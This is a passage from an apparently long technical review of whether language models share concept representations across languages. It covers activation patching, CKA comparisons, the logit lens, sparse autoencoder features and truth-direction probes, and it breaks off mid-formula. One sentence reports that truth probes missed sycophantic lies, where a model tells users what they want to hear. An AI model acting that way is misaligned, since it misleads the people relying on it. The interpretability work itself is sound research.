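| differs in one aspect of grammar | actor | actress |
| more general term | liquor | drink |
| more specific term | insect | honeybee |
| another member of the same category | skirt | dress |
| valid word in the wrong language | culture | cultura |
| related in some other way | archer | arrow |
| wrong | aunt | sheep |

Exact matches and synonyms counted as correct. On a shared sample of 120 English outputs, the three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

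In every language setting, partly correct answers were more common than completely wrong ones, so the averaged vectors often contained something about the concept even when they failed to produce the word. General terms were more common than specific ones, and other members of the same category, such as "dress" for "skirt", were also fairly common. Grammatical differences accounted for more of the errors in Russian, which has many word forms. In the last tenth of training, exact matches increased more than synonyms did.

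The annotation also helps explain why patching sometimes did better than ordinary translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch the model answered "avocado", and with the averaged vector it gave the expected "attorney". The output for Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Given French "tour", the model repeated the word unchanged without a patch but wrote "tower" with one.

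The unpatched model did not clearly lack the ability to translate in any of these cases. "Avocado" is a correct translation of "avocat", and nothing in the prompt indicates that the other meaning is wanted. The averaged vector comes partly from words such as Spanish "abogado", which means only "lawyer". Patching therefore adds information that the unpatched run lacks, and the score rises because the model translates a different sense of the word. With "tour", the model stops copying and starts translating. Körner and colleagues conclude that *some* of the apparent gains come from such changes in behaviour. They do not report what share, and the full set of labels covers only the patched outputs.

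### What is left of the averaging result

Dumas and colleagues compared their averages with vectors from single German prompts, and German nouns can be ambiguous too. "Schloss", for example, means both "castle" and "lock". A correct translation of the wrong sense would have counted as a failure. Some of the improvement from averaging may therefore be due to ambiguity, although nobody has labelled their outputs to check.

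This weakens the improvement as evidence that the shared representation is *better* than one obtained from a single language. It does much less to weaken the evidence that the languages share something. That evidence only requires the average to remain usable in a language that did not contribute to it, and in EuroLLM it remained usable. The change of sense even requires some compatibility between languages, because otherwise the Spanish and Finnish vectors would not combine into one that favours "attorney".

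The single-prompt results support this reading. When the vector came from one prompt in the same two languages as the target prompt, accuracy was no higher than in ordinary translation and sometimes lower, particularly for languages with less training data. So patching alone does not raise accuracy. The gain depends on the vectors from other languages, which may supply a clearer concept or only rule out an unwanted meaning.

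### Models trained on one language each

Körner and colleagues found signs of a shared concept space in two other models. In Apertus 8B, which learned from 1,811 languages, the patches already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. More surprisingly, patching from other languages also worked in OLMo-2 7B, even though its developers trained it on an English corpus. This is probably because the corpus accidentally included some non-English text. Patching from other languages improved over training but generally worked less well than patching from English.

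A single model may share representations across languages for several reasons. The same weights process every language, so reusing a representation saves capacity. Names, numbers and loanwords occur in several languages, and some documents mix languages. EuroLLM's training data also included translations. None of these reasons can explain a similarity between two models that have no weights in common and each learned from only one language. That similarity would have to come from what their training texts have in common. One candidate explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on similar representations as they improve because their data describe the same world.

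The models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) allow a test between separately trained models. There are over 1,000 of them, each trained on one of 350 languages with its own vocabulary. The largest have 125 million parameters and were trained on up to 1 GB of text. The researchers adjusted the amount of text for each language so that the content was comparable, because languages differ in how many bytes they need for the same content. Khmer, for example, needs almost four times as many as English.

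The 2026 ICLR workshop paper *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* compared Goldfish models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes matching inputs, such as sentences and their translations, measures how similar the vectors within each model are to one another, and scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree. A score of 0 means no agreement, and 1 means the patterns are identical up to a uniform change of scale.

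The models were more similar than baselines designed to capture the effect of their shared architecture. Similarity increased with more training data and between more closely related languages. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) had already used CKA and a fitted rotation to compare separate single-language versions of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

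Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that, for the same family, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences across 36 pairs of languages. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled one side so that no sentence was paired with its translation. For individual words, it fell from 0.38 to 0.03. English and German scored 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

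Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of roughly one billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences, so a common design does not explain the result.

Accidental foreign text is a more serious concern, as OLMo-2 illustrates, and Chang and colleagues say they cannot rule it out. Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each training corpus. In the main non-English corpora, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. For a 1 GB corpus that is about 1 MB, less text than any Goldfish model was trained on, so contamination is unlikely to explain the main results.

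The shuffled baseline is less conclusive than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they argue that the gap isolates shared meaning. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling removes those similarities too. A stricter baseline would pair sentences that match in these respects but differ in meaning.

### Moving a vector from one model to another

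Two models can have a high CKA even if neither can use the other's vectors. Suppose an English model represents CAT as (1, 0) and DOG as (−1, 0), while a German model represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA is 1 because the second arrangement is a rotation of the first. But the English vector for CAT, copied into the German model, is equally far from CAT and DOG. If the German model instead had CAT at (−1, 0) and DOG at (1, 0), the copied vector would mean DOG.

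The workshop study also reports that vectors copied from one Goldfish model into another, without a learned mapping, shifted predictions in the semantically expected direction, most strongly in early and middle layers. This result is surprising because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same axes.

Zhou and colleagues obtained a different result with raw vectors after fitting a rotation for each pair of models. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' vectors for translated sentences, the rotation is the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I, so it can turn or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. They fitted it on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested it on other pairs. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

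They then used the rotations to transfer facts about capitals. The English model processed a prompt about one country, and the researchers inserted its vector for that country into another model's prompt about a different country. A trial counted as a success if the first country's capital became more probable. The target models were French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese:

| Vector inserted into the target model | Successful trials |
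|---|---|
| the target model's own vector for the first country | 76–98% |
| the English model's vector, rotated | 66–85% |
| a random vector with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
| the English model's vector, not rotated | clearly below 50% |

The last row conflicts with the workshop study, at least for this task. The two studies used different tests, so the workshop result may hold for other predictions or layers. The workshop result would also need a control for the starting weights, since two models trained from the same random weights could end up with partly matching axes.

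The rotated vectors give better evidence of common structure, but the test may make the effect look stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues say the patch flips the prediction, but their score counts any increase in the capital's probability, even if another answer remains more likely. They also chose the best starting layer for each target language. For German, the success rate was 85% with the best layer and 79.7% when they fixed the starting layer at 2.

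The random vector is a weak control. Suppose the German prompt is about France and the patch turns "France" into an unspecified country. Paris would become less likely and every other capital more likely, including the one that counts as a success. A better control would insert the rotated vector for a third country and check whether the capital counted as a success in the original test rises just as often. A rotation fitted to mismatched sentences would show how much of the effect depends on having the right translations.

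Even with these controls, the models would share less than the languages inside EuroLLM do. In EuroLLM, a vector from one language works directly in a run in another, but between separate models the experimenter needs thousands of translations to find the rotation. The match is also loose. At layer 8, in four language pairs that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the error left after rotation was 79–93% as large as the target vectors, though most of it lay outside the directions in which those vectors vary most. By one measure, the target vectors effectively occupied between 43 and 67 of the 768 available dimensions. The structure the models share therefore seems to involve dozens of dimensions, at least for whole sentences.

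## Whether the shared concepts are language-neutral or English

The averaging test of Dumas and colleagues cannot distinguish a language-neutral concept from an English concept that the model uses for every language. Under their hypothesis H1, the vector for concept C in language ℓ is z_C + z_ℓ. Suppose that the model instead converts every word into its English equivalent and keeps a trace of the original language. The vector is then e_C + z_ℓ, where e_C represents the English word, and averaging over languages preserves e_C just as it would preserve z_C. Leaving English out of the input languages would not separate the two explanations, because the vectors for French and Chinese words would still contain e_C. H1 is not simpler either. For ten languages, it requires ten mechanisms to turn concepts into words, while a model that works through English needs nine to turn English concepts into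 words of the other languages.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what the middle layers contain:

- English is an internal *pivot*. The model converts the input into English, works out the answer and translates it at the end.
- The space is neutral. Its vectors look English only because the words available for reading them are mostly English.
- The space follows the training mix and lies closest to whichever language dominated the training text.

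The accounts can overlap, since a language-neutral space may still be closer to one language than to others. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) takes this kind of position, using a method that much later work has adopted.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* is a way of reading an intermediate vector as a word. A model normally applies its output map only to the vector from the last layer. The lens applies the same map to a vector h from an earlier layer, after the usual normalization:

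p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Each row of U is the output vector of one token, and the token whose row has the largest dot product with the normalized h gets the highest probability. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

The lens cannot detect any part of h that is at right angles to the output vectors, even if later layers use it. The lens can also make a neutral vector look English, as an invented three-dimensional example shows. The example omits the normalization to keep the numbers simple.

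| | Concept FLOWER | Language | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| output vector of "flower" | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| output vector of 花 ("flower" in Chinese) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| intermediate vector h | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The vector h has no language component, but its dot product is 6 with "flower" and 3 with 花, so the lens makes the English word about 20 times as probable (e³). If a later layer adds 2 on the language axis, the scores become 4 and 7, and the Chinese word becomes about 20 times as probable. English leads at first only because the output vector for "flower" has a larger concept component, which might result from training mainly on English text.

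### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up about 90% of the training text. Chinese made up 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion tokens. The three tasks were to translate a word after four solved examples, repeat a word in the same language, and fill a gap in a sentence that described the missing word.

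The main tests used 139 Chinese words. Each was a single token and had a single-token English translation, so the researchers could read both probabilities directly. They applied the lens to the last token of the prompt.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply. The Chinese word grew slowly and became dominant only near the end. The pattern was the same in all three model sizes, and in the largest model it had three phases:

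| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Entropy of the decoded prediction | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread. A uniform guess over the 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens recovers almost nothing from the first 40 layers.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each vector the lens can read. Their *token energy* compares h with the output vectors:

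E(h)² = (mean squared cosine between h and the output vectors) / (mean squared cosine between pairs of output vectors)

E(h) stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became the dominant decoded language. Much of the vector in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that barely affect the decoded word. For this reason, Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers contain concepts, along with information about the context and the target language, rather than a translation of the input into English words. They suggest that these concepts lie closer to English words because Llama 2 was trained on so much English.

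The patching results for Llama 2 7B are consistent with this. The final token's vector specified the output language from about layer 12, whereas the English word becomes readable only from about the middle of the model's 32 layers. So when the lens returns "flower", the vector probably already specifies Chinese as the output language, in directions that the lens does not pick up. But the results would look the same if the model first chose an English word and then translated it into a language it had already determined.

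The vocabulary partly explains why English appears. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or faster, but in the other languages English rose first. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when the vocabulary has a token for the word. However, English still came first when the models translated into the same single-token Chinese words, so missing tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

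### Content words and steering vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space close to English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

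The share of words with an English stage depended on the model. For Mandarin it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma's developers list only English as a training language, while Aya's developers list 23 languages, so the order roughly follows the training mix. The number of languages does not fully explain the differences, because English stages were more common in Mixtral than in Llama even for French and German, which are major training languages for both.

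Nouns and verbs passed through English most often, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya. This counts against the simplest version of the pivot account, in which a model composes an English sentence and then translates it, because that sentence would also contain articles and prepositions.

Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models by adding a *steering vector*, which pushes the output towards a topic. They computed each vector from the difference between sentences containing a target word, such as "animal", and contrasting sentences, using 72 target words in five languages. They counted steering as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors from English sentences worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors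 from all languages would work about equally well.

That conclusion depends on the model extracting a topic equally well from sentences in every language. If the vector from language ℓ is a neutral concept plus an error, and the error is smallest for English because the model processes English best, English vectors will work best even in a neutral space. Averaging the vectors from the other languages should reduce the errors, so it would be a useful check. The EuroLLM results for Chinese and Russian answers suggest that the averaged vector might work as well as the English one, although only half of that model's training text was English.

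In another steering experiment, English had no clear advantage. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They changed the sentiment of its continuations by adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad", or for the corresponding words in the text's own language. English worked about as well as the text's own language, with little loss of fluency. Many different words can make a sentence positive, whereas Schut and colleagues required a particular word, so an English advantage in choosing words might not show up in a measure of sentiment.

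Some of Schut and colleagues' own results suggest a shared component. They took a prompt about a capital city in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed its vectors in varying proportions. As the proportions changed, accuracy moved from one language's level to the other's and otherwise changed little, as expected if both vectors contain the same fact plus a language part. However, Llama-3.1-70B tended to answer in English when given these mixtures.

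Schut and colleagues suggest that studies may disagree because a model can represent a concept in several ways and use only some of them. The studies also use different tasks. A translation prompt has one correct next word, while open-ended writing requires the model to choose among many.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed evidence for a shared space comes from Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the model's feedforward networks out of 30 million *features*, each of which is active on few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning. They then traced which features contributed to an answer.

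The researchers gave the model the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Features for "antonym" and "small" led to features for "large", while separate features indicated the language. The overlap was smaller among the features that mattered most to the answer. After the researchers removed minor contributions, only 10 of the 27 remained in the diagrams for all three prompts.

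Three interventions tested the diagrams:

| Features suppressed | Features inserted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| small size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| the prompt's language | another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The operation, the word and the language therefore meet the criterion of independent control, at least in this example. However, changing the operation required activating the inserted synonym features at about four times their normal strength. This threshold was similar in all three languages.

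To test whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations. At each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in one version, 50 in the other and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more widely shared. Languages shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially languages with different scripts, such as French and Chinese.

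None of this rules out an English pivot, in which the model converts French and Chinese into English. The two translations would then activate the same English features, and features taken from an English prompt would work in both languages. Lindsey and colleagues rely partly on the fact that each feature activates on texts in many languages, but a pivot would produce the same pattern.

The multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the output of the English words "large" and "big" than on that of their equivalents in other languages. Answers in those other languages relied more on additional features for producing words in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but its default output is English.

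This arrangement could explain the logit lens results without an English stage in the computation. The lens measures only a vector's direct effect on the output words, not what later layers would add. If a multilingual feature promotes "large" directly but promotes "grand" only through a later feature, the lens will show "large" first. The concept would be more closely linked to English words, as Wendler and colleagues propose, but the model would not need to produce the English word to reach the French one.

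The evidence from features also has limits. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly and does not explain how attention works, which the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to depend on. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A feature analysis can also miss a language signal. Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce the effect of their fixed switch-to-English vector with any set of features from a sparse autoencoder, a related tool that splits vectors into features. A count of shared features might therefore understate how much English the middle layers contain.

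### Models with other training mixes

If models use English because they were trained on so much of it, a model trained mainly on another language should use that language instead. Wu and colleagues tested this with Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English Wikipedia sentences, the lens gave Chinese the higher probability in the middle layers and English only in the final ones. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed the reverse pattern on Chinese sentences. This is strong evidence against English as a universal pivot, because Chinese was neither the input nor the expected output language in the Baichuan-2 test.

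Japanese models provide weaker evidence. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with Swallow, which was trained further on Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese. The paper reports that English was almost absent from LLM-jp's middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. But the prompts and answers in both tasks were in Japanese, so a model with no preferred language could give the same result.

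BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mix, provides the best evidence for a neutral space. Wu and colleagues compared the vectors of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In BLOOM's middle layers, as in Llama and Baichuan-2, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences. But in BLOOM, the lens showed no dominant language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. The model can therefore have a shared space that does not look English. However, the lens may work badly on BLOOM and could have missed a pivot language.

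These models differ in much more than their training languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, removed many of the other differences by training their own small models, some with 12 layers and others with four. All but one learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the training data. Their vocabularies were built from equal amounts of the five languages.

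Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly each feature was active across five languages. If p_ℓ is the share of a feature's activity in language ℓ, its score is the entropy −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ, scaled so that 0 means activity in only one language and 1 means equal activity in all five. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the training mix. The four-layer models had similar scores in every layer. A 12-layer model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same curve as the other 12-layer models, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

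A shared space can therefore form without English. The result is weaker evidence on whether the space is neutral in a model trained mainly on English. A feature can be equally active in five languages and still have a stronger effect on English words, as the features for "large" did in Claude. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mainly on English may align their shared representations with it.

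### Probes that disagree about the same vectors

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) repeated the translation tests on models with different training mixes, with neither the input nor the answer in English. Llama-2-7B still gave English words a relatively high probability across layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. This fits the training-mix explanation, though the models also differ in other ways.

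They then compared three ways of estimating the language of a vector in open-ended text: the ordinary logit lens, the *tuned lens*, and a probe. The tuned lens adds a trained map at each layer to predict the model's final vector. The probe fits one bell-shaped cluster per language to the vectors that a layer produces for text in that language, then estimates which cluster a new vector belongs to.

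The logit lens detected the most English. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, it still gave English a high probability, while the cluster probe and the tuned lens favoured the language of the prompt. During the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, the cluster probe and the lens methods rarely agreed on the dominant language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the computation, and say they cannot determine which is closest to the truth.

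However, the two alternatives to the logit lens, the tuned lens and the cluster probe, cannot rule out a pivot through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would remove the signal they were looking for. If a vector contains an English word that the model will later translate into Chinese, the tuned lens is trained to output the Chinese word. The cluster probe has a similar weakness because it learns to identify French from vectors for French text, which would include vectors from any English stage the text passes through. If those vectors kept a trace of French, the probe could label them French even if their main content was an English concept.

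### Testing distinctions that English does not make

An experiment could remove the English word's direction from a middle-layer vector and check whether translation between two other languages fails. The result would be ambiguous. English output vectors may also contain much of the concept, so translation could fail even if the model never used an English word. In the invented example above, removing the direction of "flower" from h leaves (0.6, 1.2, 6). The concept component falls from 3 to 0.6, although h had no language component.

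A better experiment would use meanings that English combines in one word. English "know" covers both Spanish "saber" (know a fact) and "conocer" (be acquainted with), but German has "wissen" and "kennen", and Chinese makes a similar distinction. Conversely, the Chinese word 羊 can mean a sheep or a goat, while Spanish, German and English have separate words. If a model translates through the words of one language, it should lose the distinctions that those words don't make.

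The experimenter would average the vectors for "saber" with those for its Polish and Finnish equivalents, do the same for "conocer", and insert each average into a French-to-German prompt about an unrelated word. The test is whether the model still chooses correctly between "wissen" and "kennen". Running it on a mainly English model and a mainly Chinese one would give different predictions for the three accounts:

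| Account | Mainly English model | Mainly Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot in every model | confuses "wissen" and "kennen" | confuses "wissen" and "kennen" |
| neutral space | keeps both distinctions | keeps both distinctions |
| space that follows the training mix | tends to confuse "wissen" and "kennen" | tends to confuse "Schaf" (sheep) and "Ziege" (goat) |

The experiment would need many such word pairs, and the model would have to translate them correctly without a patch. Otherwise, a failure might mean only that the model had seen too little German. Ideally, the models would differ only in their dominant language, much as Harrasse and colleagues' models differ in their share of English.

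A positive result would rule out a pivot made of isolated English words, but not one made of English words in context. A model may represent "know" differently in "know a person" and "know that it rained", and could use those two representations for "conocer" and "saber". The more such distinctions an English-based representation can make, the less it differs in practice from a neutral concept that lies close to English.

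## Directions for grammar, truth and toxicity tested across languages

A model could use a single internal direction for "plural" when writing both English "are" and Italian "sono". Dumas and colleagues replaced whole vectors, so their experiments can't show this. Other researchers have isolated individual directions for grammar, truth and toxicity, often in one language, and tested them in others.

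### Grammatical features in a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks a model's vector into a sum of a few parts. It learns a long list of directions v₁, v₂, …, which are its features, and approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Locatello and colleagues showed that searching for unspecified concepts requires assumptions, and sparsity is the main one here.

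Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama's training text was English, while Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. Each autoencoder had about 33,000 features. The researchers looked for shared grammatical features in four steps:

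1. For each combination of language and concept, such as past tense in Polish, they trained a probe on sentences with grammatical labels.
2. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected the probe's output.
3. They kept the 32 features with the largest effects.
4. They measured the overlap between these lists (intersection over union) across the 23 languages.

The overlap reached 50%, while two random lists of 32 features would almost never share one. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so shared grammatical features do not seem to require training data balanced across languages.

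Concepts also shared features with each other. The average overlap between two concepts was 13.9%, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their multilingual features. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words such as French "il", which express both. Features common to many languages may therefore not fully separate one grammatical concept from another.

The researchers then removed from Llama's vectors every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. The probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The second result is more informative, because a feature shared by only two closely related languages counts as "multilingual" under the first definition. But both results measure the probes' performance, and the researchers had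 selected the features for their influence on those same probes.

To test the effect on the model's own output, the researchers had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature per concept by hand and set it to a multiple of its largest observed value during translation. Changing one feature was often enough to change the concept, such as turning a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and it rarely altered other concepts, but for some concepts it often failed. The right strength depended on the concept and the language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

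The autoencoders learned mainly from English text, which may exaggerate how much the languages share. Replacing Llama's vectors with their reconstructions preserved about 93% of its predictive performance in English but 81% in Chinese, on a scale where replacing them with zeros preserves 0%. A feature that Llama uses only for Chinese could therefore be missing from the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many such features in other models, mostly in middle to late layers.

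### A single direction that changes the verb

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction that changes the model's output. The paper avoids sparse autoencoders because they find apparently meaningful features even in untrained models, and because separate training runs on the same model can produce different features.

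The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one grammatical property:

| Construction | Prompts | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| number agreement | "The man near the cabinet" / "The men near the cabinet" | "is" / "are" |
| pronoun gender | "James lied because" / "Mary lied because" | "he" / "she" |
| filler and gap | "I know that she saw" / "I know what she saw" | "the" / "." |

Suppose that b is a vector from the run with "The man", s is the corresponding vector from the run with "The men", and a is a direction of length 1. The experimenter replaces b with

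b + ((s − b) · a) a

This is a partial patch with a one-dimensional subspace. For example, in two dimensions, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (5, 0) and s = (0, 10). The coordinates of b and s along a are 3 and 8, so the new vector is b + (8 − 3)a = (8, 4). Training adjusts a until this replacement makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely.

Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction in one language and applied it in others. For example, they could test whether the English direction changed the model's next word from "è" to "sono" after "L'uomo vicino alla tavola". They used four models with 1 to about 3.5 billion parameters and 15 languages, although no construction covered every language. In all three constructions, directions from other languages worked significantly better than two controls. One control applied a direction to a different construction, and the other paired the prompts with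 unrelated next words.

This is stronger evidence of a shared grammatical direction than overlap between feature lists. A partial patch may work by a route the model does not normally use, but such a route would be less likely to work in a language not used in the training. The sentences followed similar templates in each language, so a direction might still have encoded matching words instead of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues tested new answer words for number agreement and the filler–gap construction, and the directions still mostly transferred better than the controls.

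Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every position analysed. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. In the filler–gap construction, for example, related languages did no better than the full set. Larger models did not show significantly more or less transfer overall, but grammatical distance mattered slightly more in them at several positions. That contrasts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. However, the models tested for transfer cover a narrow range of sizes, and two languages can share many features without sharing a direction for one grammatical rule.

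### Why truth takes two directions

A probe can often tell from a model's internal vector whether a statement such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true. But probes trained on such statements may fail when the statements contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by fitting two directions. They used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, in affirmative and negated versions. They took the vector at each statement's last token from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and approximated it as

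a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average vector for statements with the same topic and polarity. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The researchers used least squares to find the vectors t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared error. The formula predicts a different displacement from μ for each kind of statement:

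| Statement | τ | p | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bhopal is in India" | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| "Bhopal is in Italy" | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| "Bhopal is not in India" | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |
| "Bhopal is not in Italy" | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The *general truth direction*, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive direction*, t_P, points the same way for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. The product of truth τ (1 if true, −1 if false) and polarity p (1 if affirmative, −1 if negated) is 1 whenever the statement would be true without "not". For "Bhopal is not in India", t_P may therefore track whether Bhopal is in India, while t_G tracks whether the whole statement is true.

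A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P, because nothing in its data separates the two. For negated statements, the step from false to true lies along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe can't separate true and false negated statements. If t_P is stronger, the probe classifies them backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this reversal in early layers. A probe trained on simple affirmative facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 it systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It handled negation well in the middle layers. This would make sense if the model first represents the match between Bhopal and India and processes "not" later.

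Least squares would return two vectors here even if one were enough, so Bürger and colleagues tested the number of dimensions separately. They averaged the true statements and the false statements within each topic, which removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. The two directions along which these averages varied most accounted for over 60% of the variation and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or German translations, did not reveal a third prominent direction. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

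Bürger and colleagues treat two dimensions as a minimum. After they removed both directions from the training vectors, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that the model has further cues specific to that topic. The second dimension may become less important in stronger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements agree more closely in more capable models.

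A direction for factual truth also does not detect every kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

### Truth and negation in other languages

Bürger and colleagues translated the first 50 statements in each of their 12 English sets into German. A classifier trained only on English vectors was a few percentage points less accurate on the German statements than on English ones. The facts were the same in both languages, so topic-specific cues may have helped the classifier, alongside the general truth direction. The test covered only one other language, which is closely related to English. It also included no interventions, so it does not show that the model uses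 the English direction when it processes German.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,500 claims in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. It compared each model's verdicts on whether the claims were true with probes fitted separately to each language. Both were scored by AUROC, the probability that a random true claim receives a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Outside English, the probes averaged 0.910 and the models' own verdicts averaged 0.823. In Arabic, the verdicts of a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 0.523, close to chance, while a probe on the same model scored 0.871.

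The separate probes show that each language has *a* truth direction, but it may be a different direction in each. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the truth subspace of another language is rotated relative to the English one, so the part of the model that produces the verdict reads it badly. For each language, they fitted a correction to 750 claims paired with their English versions:

h → (h − μ_ℓ) R_ℓ + μ_en

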